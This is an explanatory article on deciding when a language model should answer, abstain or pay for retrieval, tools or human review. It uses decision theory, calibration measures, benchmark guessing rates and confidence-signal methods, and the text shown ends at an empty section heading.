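# Deciding when a language model should pay for retrieval, tools or human checking

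## The choice between answering, checking and declining

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers set its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, by training it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text and then to follow instructions. The parameters stay fixed after training. When someone asks the model a factual question and gives it nothing else to read, the answer comes from the parameters alone, and they contain no index that shows whether a given fact is present or missing.

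A language model can state falsehoods fluently because it produces a date for an obscure treaty the same way it produces the capital of France. Both sentences read equally well, since the training text held countless sentences of that shape, though perhaps none with that date. Scoring makes the problem worse. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that most scoreboards rank models by accuracy, so over thousands of questions a model that guesses looks better than a careful one that admits uncertainty. Models differ in how often they decline to answer. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini gave no specific answer 52% of the time and its o4-mini 1%.

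The remedy is outside evidence. A *check* is any paid step that brings in such evidence before anyone uses the answer. *Retrieval* fetches documents from a search engine or database for the model to read. A *tool* is a program that the model can call, such as a calculator or a price list. A *verifier*, usually a second model or a piece of software, inspects a draft answer for mistakes. A human reviewer can do all of this and also notice that the wrong question was asked. A *checking policy* is a rule for deciding in each case whether to answer, pay for a check or *abstain*, which means declining to answer.

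### One question, five actions

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether it is safe to add fluconazole, an antifungal drug. (It is risky: fluconazole slows the breakdown of warfarin in the liver, and the patient may bleed.)

The model can simply answer. Warfarin is an old and much-discussed drug, so the reply will probably be right. The model would write just as fluently about a drug approved last spring, but it would have much less information to draw on.

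The model can search first and read the official labelling of both drugs. This helps if the search returns the right pages, but a page about a related drug with a milder interaction could turn a right answer into a wrong one. Searching well also takes some prior knowledge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) note in *AA-Omniscience* that a model has to understand context and acronyms to search efficiently. If the question came from a doctor's note that said only "VKA", the model would first have to recognise the abbreviation for vitamin K antagonist, the class that includes warfarin.

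The model can run a tool, in this case a database that takes two drug names and returns a severity grade. The result is precise but narrow, because the database may have no entry for a herbal supplement and the grade for a pair doesn't reflect this patient's dose.

The model can *defer* by handing the decision to a person. A pharmacist can look at the dose, the latest blood tests and the reason for the prescription, none of which appeared in the question. But pharmacists also make mistakes, and they make more when they are rushed.

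The model can also abstain. This is sometimes the safe choice, but a patient who gets no answer still has two boxes of pills and may take both.

| Action | Money | Delay | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from parameters | The tokens of the answer | Seconds to minutes | Only the reader's |
| Search | A search fee, plus the tokens of every page the model reads | One or more extra rounds | The reader's, if the sources need a look |
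| Run a tool | A licence or a fee per call | Usually short | Upkeep by whoever runs the database |
| Ask a person | Minutes of wages | Minutes to days, depending on the queue | A professional's, taken from other cases |
| Abstain | Almost nothing | The question stays open | The asker has to start again elsewhere |

*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and reports their prices, lists Anthropic's strongest public model at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At those rates, reading 10,000 tokens of retrieved documents costs 8 cents and writing a 1,000-token answer costs 4 cents. Five minutes of a pharmacist's time, assuming $60 an hour, costs $5, about forty times as much as the two together.

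Delay varies even when the model uses no outside source. At its maximum effort setting, Fable 5.2 takes about 232 seconds to begin its answer. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives 3.3 seconds for that OpenAI model at low effort and 267 seconds at the top setting. Longer reasoning costs money and takes time, but it does not count as a check because it brings in no outside evidence.

These prices are weighed against the *error cost*, which is the harm of acting on a wrong answer, measured in the same units as the price of a check. The error cost is a bleed for the patient and close to nothing for somebody settling a pub argument about antifungals, so the sensible action may differ even when they ask exactly the same question.

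### Coverage and risk

Researchers have studied the simplest version of this choice, answer or abstain, under the name *selective prediction*: a system answers only some cases so that the answers it does give are more reliable. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, give the standard definitions, citing El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017). The system has two parts, a function f that produces an answer to input x and a selector g that outputs 1 to answer and 0 to abstain. Two numbers describe how it performs:

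- *Coverage* is P(g(x) = 1), the share of cases that the system answers itself.
- *Selective risk* is E[ℓ(f(x), y) | g(x) = 1], where y is the true answer and ℓ is the loss. If a wrong answer counts 1 and a right one 0, this is the error rate among the cases that the system answers itself.

The selector usually compares a *confidence signal* with a threshold. A confidence signal is any number that estimates how likely an answer is to be right, and the model's own probabilities are one source. The system answers if the signal is at or above the threshold and abstains if it is below.

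In an invented example, a model drafts ten answers with confidences of 95, 95, 90, 90, 80, 70, 60, 50, 40 and 30%. The answers at 70, 50 and 30% are wrong, and the other seven are right.

| Threshold | Answers given | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |
| 50% | 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 60% | 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 70% | 6 | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 80% | 5 | 50% | 0 | 0% |

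Coverage falls from the top of the table to the bottom, and risk mostly falls with it. The exception is the step from 60% to 70%, which raises risk because the answer it removes was right. In the last row, the system gets all five of its remaining answers right, but it withholds two right answers along with the three wrong ones. Five right answers are also weak evidence of reliability, since a system that errs 30% of the time would still get five in a row right about once in six tries.

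When checks are available, the system need not decline the cases below the threshold. Those are the natural cases to send to a search tool or a pharmacist, and the threshold then determines how many checks the operator pays for.

### Two ways for a confidence signal to be good

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy, so answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Ranking* is how well a confidence signal places right answers above wrong ones, whatever its numerical values, and a signal can be well calibrated but rank answers poorly, or the reverse.

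If the same ten answers all had a confidence of 70%, the signal would be calibrated, since seven of the ten are right, but it would be useless for choosing among them. Any threshold up to 70% would let all ten through at a risk of 30%, and any higher threshold would block all ten. An operator with the money to check three answers could do no better with this signal than by picking three at random.

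Halving the original confidences, so that they run from 47.5% down to 15%, makes them uncalibrated, because the average confidence is now 35% while accuracy is still 70%. The order of the answers stays the same, so the operator can still reach every row of the table by halving the threshold. Sending the bottom three answers for checking still catches two of the three errors. But until someone rescales the numbers, the operator can't read 40% as a chance of being right and weigh it against a price.

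A common measure of ranking is AUROC. It pairs each right answer with each wrong one and gives the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. The seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs, and the original signal orders 18 of them correctly, or 86%. Halving the confidences leaves the score at 86%. The constant signal ties on every pair, so it scores 50%, the same as chance.

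The constant signal is an invented extreme, but real models can have a milder form of the same fault. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained small models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it themselves or delegate it to a stronger system. They counted a mathematics question as solvable if at least one of five attempts was correct. One version of Qwen3-4B, trained on a stronger model's written explanations, chose to solve 82.4% of the questions, almost exactly the 81.8% it could solve. Yet only 79.0% of its individual decisions were correct, fewer than if it had attempted every question. These figures imply that it could have solved more than half of the questions it delegated, so anyone paying for the stronger system would have spent most of that money unnecessarily. They also imply that about one in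 nine of all the questions were ones the model attempted but could not solve.

### How readily current models guess

A model can also act as its own selector and reply that it does not know. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark by Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, measures how often the leading models do so when they should. The model must answer difficult factual questions with short answers, without documents or tools. Its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades each reply. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement of uncertainty counts as not attempted.

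From these grades the firm computes what it calls the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to get right. It is easily confused with the share of all questions that the model gets wrong, or the share of its answers that are wrong, both of which can be far lower. "Guessing rate" is a fair description, except that a lucky guess counts as correct and so drops out of the formula, and a wrong answer may come from a firmly embedded error rather than a guess.

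Guessing rates vary widely among current models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) adds 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort and Carbon at high effort; at medium effort, Carbon's rate is only 4%. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 of the test cut the set from 6,000 questions to 3,000 and removed those that had become too easy, so its scores are not directly comparable with the 81% that Jackson and colleagues reported for GPT-5 in 2025.

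A model can have a low guessing rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has the third-lowest rate in the firm's ranking, at 8%. Judging what a user would get also requires the model's accuracy, and for four of the large models we can use the firm's figures to roughly reconstruct coverage and selective risk. The firm's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so any two of accuracy, net score and guessing rate determine the third. The table excludes partially correct answers.

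| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Guessing rate | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2.1% | 4% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4.6% | 11% | 63% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 83% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | about 57% | 91% | 13% |

Fable 5.2 guesses more readily than Opus 5.5, but a smaller share of its answers is wrong because it has learned more of the facts. Argon is the most reliable of the four when it answers, but it answers only half the questions. These results are for hard questions without tools. On everyday questions, coverage would be higher and risk lower.

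Which of these models is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the net score, the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, and Fable 5.2 leads with 67, ahead of Carbon at 54 and Argon at 46. If a wrong answer did ten times as much harm as a right one did good, the order would reverse, with Argon scoring about 27, Carbon about 12 and Fable 5.2 about −41.

Those calculations assign no value to an abstention, which understates its usefulness wherever a check is available. An abstention identifies a question that might merit a search or a pharmacist's time, whereas a fluent wrong answer gives no sign that a check is needed. Jackson and colleagues made this point about Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model that in 2025 answered only 16% of the questions correctly but had a guessing rate of 26%, which was low for the time. They thought such models might be particularly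 suitable for work with tools, because good calibration lets a system route questions to the tools efficiently.

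## When a check is worth its price

To route questions to tools efficiently, an operator has to compare what a check costs with what it saves. Decision theorists have worked out how to do this, notably Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Ronald Howard in "Information Value Theory" (1966).

For a single case, the operator lists the available actions, such as answering, abstaining or asking a reviewer. The expected cost of an action is its price plus the probability that it ends in an error, multiplied by the error cost. Without a check, the operator takes the action with the lowest expected cost. A check returns some result y, which changes the probability that the draft answer is right and may change which action is cheapest. Nobody knows y in advance, so the operator averages over the possible results:

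value of the check = min_a E[cost of a] − E_y[ min_a E[cost of a | y] ]

A check is worth buying if its *value of information* exceeds its price. Decision theorists define this value as the expected loss from the best action without the check, minus the expected loss from the best action after it.

A check has value only if its result could change the action. If one action has the lowest expected cost whatever the result, its average expected cost over all the results equals its expected cost today, so the subtraction gives zero, however much anyone learns from the check. If a pharmacist is going to review the warfarin question in any case, a search beforehand wastes money unless it makes the review quicker or better. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) traces the principle to David Blackwell's 1951 work on comparing experiments, in which information has value only relative to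 a decision and the actions available.

The value of a check can't be negative for an ideal decision-maker either, because they can always ignore the result and act as before. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. The expected payoff of any fixed action is a straight line when plotted against the decision-maker's belief. Taking the highest line at each belief gives a curve that bends upwards, so the average payoff over a spread of beliefs is at least as high as the payoff at the average belief.

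The proof assumes that the decision-maker uses Bayes' rule to update probabilities on new evidence, which language models often fail to do. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) distinguishes the expected gain from the gain a model realises, which is negative when misleading documents leave the model more uncertain than before. In practice, a check can therefore do harm beyond the resources it uses.

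### A worked example

Suppose a draft answer is 85% likely to be right, an error costs 100, and abstaining costs 10. A reviewer costs 6 and is assumed to err 2% of the time, a simplification that a later section examines. The expected cost of review is then 6 + 0.02 × 100 = 8.

The model can also run a search, which has an 80% chance of supporting the draft and raising confidence to 97%, and a 20% chance of contradicting it and lowering confidence to 37%. Weighted by probability, the two figures average to the original 85%, as they must if the original confidence was sound.

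| Action | No search (85%) | Search supports (97%) | Search contradicts (37%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 15 | 3 | 63 |
| Abstain | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Review | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Cheapest | Review, 8 | Answer, 3 | Review, 8 |

Without the search, the best action is review, which costs 8. With it, the operator answers directly when the search supports the draft and sends it to review otherwise, at an expected cost of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 4. The search is therefore worth up to 8 − 4 = 4 per case, and at a price of 1 it saves 3 on average.

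If an error costs only 10, answering straight away has an expected cost of 1.5, the lowest of any option. If a search supports the answer, that expected cost falls to 0.3, and the operator still answers. In a fifth of cases the search contradicts the answer. Answering would then cost 6.3 and review 6.2, so the operator switches to review and saves 0.1. The search is therefore worth 0.02 on average.

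| Error cost | Best without search | If search supports | If search contradicts | Value of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Answer, 0.75 | Answer | Answer | 0 |
| 10 | Answer, 1.5 | Answer | Review | 0.02 |
| 50 | Review, 7 | Answer | Review | 4.4 |
| 100 | Review, 8 | Answer | Review | 4.0 |
| 300 | Abstain, 10 | Answer | Abstain | 0.8 |
| 400 | Abstain, 10 | Abstain | Abstain | 0 |

As the stakes rise, the value of the search here rises and then falls. When errors do little harm, the operator answers regardless of what the search returns. When they do great harm, even a 97% chance of being right is too low, and the operator abstains regardless of the result. A check of fixed strength eventually becomes useless, so higher stakes call for stronger checks.

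The value of the search also depends on the operator's alternatives. With an error cost of 100 and no reviewer, the search would be worth 5.6, because without it the operator would abstain at a cost of 10. If the operator had to use the draft whatever the search found, the search would be worth nothing, because the expected cost with it would be 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 63 = 15, the same as without it.

A check that only confirms or contradicts the draft also has a maximum value. If it were perfect, the operator could answer for free 85% of the time and pay for review otherwise, at an expected cost of 1.2, so such a check can be worth at most 8 − 1.2 = 6.8. Many searches do more, since the documents may contain a better answer. Suppose the answer in a contradicting document is right 55% of the time. With an error cost of 10, using that answer costs 4.5, which beats review at 6.2, and the value of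 the search rises from 0.02 to 0.36. With an error cost of 100, having that answer doesn't change the value of the search, because a 45% chance of error is still far worse than review.

### Chow's rule

If the only actions are to answer and to abstain, the comparison reduces to a threshold. Write p for the probability that the answer is right, L for the error cost and A for the cost of abstaining. Answering has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, so it is the better choice when (1 − p)L ≤ A, which rearranges to

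p ≥ 1 − A/L

C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition machines that could "reject" an input they could not classify safely. With the costs in the example, the threshold is 1 − 10/100 = 90%, so an answer with an 85% chance of being correct falls short. If abstaining costs as much as an error, the threshold is zero and the system should always answer.

The same formula applies when a reviewer is available. The operator replaces A with the expected cost of the cheapest alternative to answering, here 8, and the threshold becomes 92%. A search that confirms or contradicts the draft has value only if some result can move the confidence across that threshold. This is why the search is worth almost nothing when an error costs 10. Review then costs 6.2, the threshold is 38%, and a contradicting search lowers the confidence to 37%, only just below it. When an error costs 400,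 the threshold is 97.5%, and a supporting search leaves the confidence just below it.

### Confidence targets

The same rule can serve as an instruction to the model. In 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI proposed that test questions should state a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

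p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when the model's probability of being right exceeds t. The penalty is 1 for a target of 50%, 3 for a target of 75% (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2) and 9 for a target of 90%.

This is Chow's rule on a different scale. Compared with a right answer, abstaining loses 1 point and a mistake loses 1 + t/(1 − t) = 1/(1 − t) points. Substituting these for A and L in 1 − A/L gives t.

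Ordinary accuracy scoring has a confidence target of zero, and Artificial Analysis' net score has a target of 50%. The later version of the OpenAI work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), drops the penalty for wrong answers and instead awards t points for abstaining. The incentives are identical but easier to grasp. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, guessing is better only when the model is more than 75% sure. Neither the penalty scheme nor the abstention scheme includes the option of paying for a check.

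### Several checks in sequence

When more than one check is available, the operator also has to decide which to use first and when to stop. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) solves a version of this problem in which Pandora faces several closed boxes. Box i costs c_i to open and contains an unknown reward x_i, independent of the other rewards. Pandora opens boxes one at a time, can stop whenever she likes, and keeps only the best reward she has found.

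Weitzman assigns each box a *reservation price* z_i. This is the guaranteed reward that would leave Pandora indifferent between taking it at once and paying to open the box with the guarantee as a fallback. If opening takes no time, it solves

c_i = E[max(x_i − z_i, 0)]

so the cost of opening equals the expected excess of the reward over z_i. The best policy is to open the box with the highest reservation price, and to stop once the best reward so far exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed. Each z_i depends only on its own box, which saves Pandora from having to plan every possible sequence.

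The resulting order can put first an option that is worth less on its own. In Weitzman's example, a firm can research two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 and, after one period, yields savings of 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and, after two periods, yields 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. At 10% interest per period, researching only alpha is worth 55.5 and researching only omega is worth 19.7. The firm should still try omega first, because it can stop if omega succeeds and turn to alpha if it fails. Starting with omega has an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. With delay included, the reservation prices are about 58 for omega and 56 for alpha.

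Checks often resemble a simpler case that Weitzman also solves, in which each box holds either a success worth R, with probability p, or nothing. The reservation price is then R − c/p, so when every success is worth the same, the searcher should start with the lowest ratio of cost to probability of success, c/p. Suppose a search costs 1 and settles half of all questions, a database costs 0.2 and settles 5%, and a pharmacist costs 6 and settles 98%. The ratios are 2, 4 and about 6.1, so the search comes first even though the database is cheaper. Following that order costs 3.95 per question on average, compared with 4.0 when starting with the database and about 6 when starting with the pharmacist.

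Two of Weitzman's assumptions fit language models badly. The first is that the boxes are independent. Two searches may return copies of the same mistaken page, and Weitzman warns that the best strategy could be very complicated when rewards are correlated. The second is that Pandora must open a box before taking it. *Pandoras box*, a later analysis of the model, observes that the rule's simplicity depends on this assumption. A draft answer violates it because the draft can be used unchecked, which is often sensible. The reservation price is a good guide to the order in which to try checks, but deciding whether to try any still requires the value-of-information comparison.

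Looking only one check ahead can also lead an operator to buy no searches when two would be worth their price. When an error costs 400, a single search in the worked example is worth nothing because a supporting result leaves the confidence at 97%, just under the threshold for answering. A second search of the same quality, conditionally independent of the first given whether the draft is true, would raise the confidence to about 99.5% if both results supported the draft. The operator could search up to twice, answer only if both results are supportive, and otherwise abstain. This policy has an expected cost of about 4.4 before the price of the searches, compared with 10 for abstaining at once.

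### Choosing questions for the user

Asking the user a question is a check too, since the reply is evidence that the model lacks, and its price is the user's attention. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned the rule into a procedure for deciding when to ask:

1. The model lists what the user might want, or might be suffering from, and gives each possibility a probability.
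2. It considers a small set of closed questions and, for each possibility, predicts how the user would reply.
3. For each imagined reply, it revises the probabilities and works out the expected payoff of the best action.
4. It averages these payoffs over the replies, then subtracts the payoff of acting now and the cost of asking.
5. If the best question has a positive net value, the model asks it and starts again. Otherwise it acts.

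Dong and colleagues tested the value-of-information method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, recommending a flight and shopping online from a vague request. They compared it with asking no questions, asking a fixed number, prompting the model to ask when unsure, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Because a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess, the method kept asking about the disease after a confidence threshold would have stopped, even though the penalty per question was the same.

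The scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the combined animal and disease task show where the method struggles:

| Cost per question | Best rival | Rival's score | Value-of-information method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Threshold of 90% | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Threshold of 90% | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Five questions every time | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Threshold of 50% | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | −0.96 |

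The comparison favors the competing methods, because the researchers tried nine settings at each cost and reported the best, while the new method had nothing to tune. Still, at the highest cost the new method did worse than staying silent. That should not happen on average if the probabilities are accurate, so the model probably overestimated how much it would learn. Its probabilities were reasonably calibrated for animals but less so for diseases, where an overestimate matters more.

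REVOIR, a method from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, works similarly. They compared it with a version that picks questions by how much they reduce uncertainty, whether or not the answer improves. On ambiguous factual questions, with the small model Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR reached its best correctness score of 0.55 after an average of 5.6 questions. The other version asked up to nine and stayed below 0.54. The difference in correctness is slight, so the main benefit is asking fewer questions. The gain was larger on planning household tasks around a user's hidden preferences. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many.

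REVOIR also asked fewer questions when the simulated user could correct a wrong answer afterwards. Waiting for a correction means the user supplies information only when it turns out to matter. This makes sense where mistakes are easy to undo, but not where they could cause serious harm, such as missing a drug interaction. Language models played the users in these tests, so the results don't show how soon real people would tire of the questions.

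### Where the premises give way

The rule needs an error cost in the same units as the price of a check, and few operators have that figure. Kalai and colleagues observe that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up load limit for a lift, and the 2025 paper from OpenAI describes matching test penalties to real harms as impractical. A later section covers possible sources for error costs. However, an operator who knows only the rough order of magnitude will usually make the right choice. In the worked example, a search priced at 1 is worth buying for any error cost between about 18 and 292.

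Errors in the probabilities do more damage. Suppose the search is weaker than the operator believes, so that the answer is 90% likely to be right after a supporting result and 65% after a contradicting one. These still average to 85%, so the operator can't detect the error from overall accuracy. The operator keeps answering whenever the search supports the answer, at an expected cost of 10 rather than the assumed 3. The policy now costs 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6 per case, compared with 8 for reviewing everything. Even before counting the price of the search, using it adds 1.6 per case, when the operator expected it to save 4.0.

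Kalai and colleagues found direct evidence that models misjudge their own chances of being right. They gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stated the credit for abstaining in each prompt. The models abstained more as the credit rose, but not nearly enough. When the credit was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 for a wrong answer, all four scored below zero, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them. Results for newer models on AA-Omniscience vary. Under the tenfold penalty considered earlier, Gemini 4 Argon stays above zero and Claude Fable 5.2 falls below it, although neither model was told of any such penalty. One proposed remedy, Calibrate-Then-Act, gives the model explicit probabilities to reason from, and a later section discusses it with similar methods.

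The value of a check is also hard to learn from experience. *ToolGate* (2026), a study of when AI agents that work with images should call tools, notes that a single run shows what happened with the call or without it, but not both. An operator therefore can't tell from ordinary logs what a check was worth in a particular case, and has to run some cases both ways or compare large groups of similar ones.

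Adding up expected costs assumes that a saving in one place can offset a harm in another. In the example, reviewing every case leaves 2% of answers wrong. Searching first leaves 2.8% wrong, because 3% of the supported answers are wrong and nobody reviews those answers. Searching first saves 4.8 per case in reviewers' fees but adds 0.8 in expected harm, or eight more errors per thousand cases. That is a good trade for a company settling small refunds. But if the errors result in bleeds, patients bear the harm while the hospital keeps the savings, and an operator might reasonably set a limit on errors instead. Weitzman also notes that his model leaves out risk aversion. Averaging makes a 1% chance of losing 10,000 equal to a certain loss of 100, which is wrong for anyone whom the larger loss would ruin.

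Finally, working out the value of a check costs money. In its question-answering tests, REVOIR simulated a reply to each of five candidate questions under each of five guesses about the user's intent, or 25 replies per turn. After each reply, it updated its estimate of that intent and drafted an answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues treat this computing cost as marginal, which is fair when the check would take up a person's time but harder to defend when the check is a search. At Fable 5.2's prices, writing 25 replies of 100 tokens costs 10 cents, while reading 10,000 tokens of documents costs 8 cents. For checks that cheap, an operator does better to work out a threshold in advance and apply it to every case.

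## Signals that a model may be wrong

To apply a threshold, an operator needs a confidence signal for every case. Researchers have proposed dozens, and nearly all belong to six families. These differ in how much they cost to run and how much access to the model they require.

| Family | Access needed | Extra cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model's probability for each token | Almost none beyond a draft answer |
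| Agreement among samples | Text only | Several more answers, and a comparison of their meanings |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens, or one extra call |
| Classifier on hidden states | The model's internal activations, plus answers marked right or wrong for training | Almost none after training |
| Self-verification | The probabilities of "True" and "False" | One short extra call |
| Features of the question | None | A database lookup |

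Most of these signals require a draft answer. Drafting adds work only if the system then searches and answers again instead of using the draft as its final answer. *Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) found that drafting took nearly as long as answering with one retrieved passage.

### Probabilities and samples

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The simplest signal is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Researchers usually take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and often divide by the number of tokens so that long answers don't look doubtful just because they are long.

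Two other signals describe how probability is distributed across tokens at each step. The *top-two margin* is the gap between the two most likely tokens. *Entropy*, −Σ p log₂ p, is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.

Suppose a model says that American regulators approved warfarin for human use in 1954, and writes the year as two tokens, "195" and "4".

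| Token | Probabilities of the candidates | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "195" | 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.16 bits |
| "4" | 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.30 | 1.30 bits |

The whole answer has a probability of 0.98 × 0.60, or 59%. *UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) averages the margins over the answer and subtracts the result from 1 to get a single uncertainty score, here 0.365. Averaging dilutes the signal because nearly all the doubt concerns the last digit. The mean entropy is 0.73 bits, little more than half the entropy of the last digit, so some methods use the maximum instead.

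Margin and entropy can also disagree. If "4" kept its 60% but the other 40% were spread evenly over eight other digits, the margin would rise to 0.55, a sign of more confidence, but the entropy would also rise, to 2.17 bits, a sign of less. Kotte got the best results from the margin when extracting camera settings from photo searches, a task in which a few tokens decide the output.

Token probabilities also mix doubt about the fact with doubt about the wording. "1954" and "It was in 1954" are the same answer, but the model splits probability between them. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a remedy called *semantic entropy*. The system samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes entropy over the groups. If six of ten samples say 1954, three say 1955 and one says 1950, the semantic entropy is 1.30 bits however the model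 phrased them. This requires generating ten answers instead of one, although a small classifier can learn to predict semantic entropy from the model's hidden states without sampling. Neither method can detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

### Asking the model, or reading its internal state

Operators of hosted models may not be able to get usable probabilities. Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026) couldn't get them for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash or Claude Sonnet 5 through the service they used, so in *Beyond Self-Knowledge* they asked each model to state its confidence along with a provisional answer.

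On 3,000 factual questions, GPT-5.5's average stated confidence was 85%, but only 36% of its answers without retrieval matched the reference exactly. The corresponding figures were 88% and 38% for Gemini, and 66% and 23% for Claude. Exact matching rejects some right answers with different wording, so the true gap is smaller, but it is probably still large. Stated confidence was better at ranking answers than at estimating accuracy, though its correlation with the quality of the final answer was only about 0.3. When Sah and colleagues tuned a confidence threshold for retrieval on separate questions, the best setting for GPT-5.5 and Gemini was 100%, so any stated doubt triggered a search. GPT-5.5 then searched on at least 95.8% of the questions in every dataset, so the threshold prevented few searches.

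Stated confidence looks no better on longer tasks. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as agents, which plan and call tools over up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number.

With access to the model itself, an operator can train a classifier on its *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that each layer computes while the model writes. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, average these numbers over the tokens of an answer and train a classifier to predict whether the answer is right. They scored the resulting decisions over a range of error costs, with 1 as a perfect score, and averaged the results over six models:

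| Task | Model's own probability | The same probability, rescaled | Best hidden-state classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Tool calls | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Summaries of scientific papers | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Rescaling alone brought most of the improvement. The hidden states added a worthwhile amount for tool calls and almost nothing for summaries.

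### When self-verification helps

In self-verification, the model answers and then judges its own answer. This brings in no outside evidence, so it is a confidence signal rather than a check. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested it on multiple-choice questions with five small open models. Each model picked the option with the highest average log-probability per token. A second prompt then asked whether that answer was correct, and the signal was

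P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

computed from the model's probabilities for the next token. ARC-Challenge, one of the two tests, consists of difficult science questions. The other, TruthfulQA, asks about matters on which many people hold false beliefs. The table gives AUROC, the measure of ranking on which chance scores 50%. "Average" and "sum" are the log-probability of the chosen option with and without division by its length.

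| Model | ARC: average | ARC: sum | ARC: self-verification | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: sum | TruthfulQA: self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 56% | 75% | 89% | 59% | 74% | 67% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 56% | 69% | 77% | 61% | 63% | 55% |
| Phi-2 | 55% | 69% | 76% | 59% | 66% | 61% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 48% | 54% | 53% | 56% | 50% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 51% | 53% | 46% | 61% | 58% | 49% |

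On ARC, self-verification ranked answers far better than average log-probability for three of the models, partly because that baseline was close to chance. On TruthfulQA, the plain sum, which needs no second call, beat self-verification for all five models. That comparison is slightly uneven because the highest sum sometimes belongs to a different option, and Phalod scored the sum on the options it selected. TinyLlama's 36% means it tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. A prompt that presented the task as an audit raised Qwen-1.5B from 55% to 62% on TruthfulQA.

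Phalod suggests that a model can detect fragile reasoning but may miss a fluently worded false statement. That would make sense, since a misconception learned in training looks as plausible on the second reading as on the first. But the two tests differ in many other ways, and results from such small models are poor evidence about the strongest current ones. Before adding the extra call, it would help to compare it with the probabilities already available.

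### Simple estimates against complex pipelines

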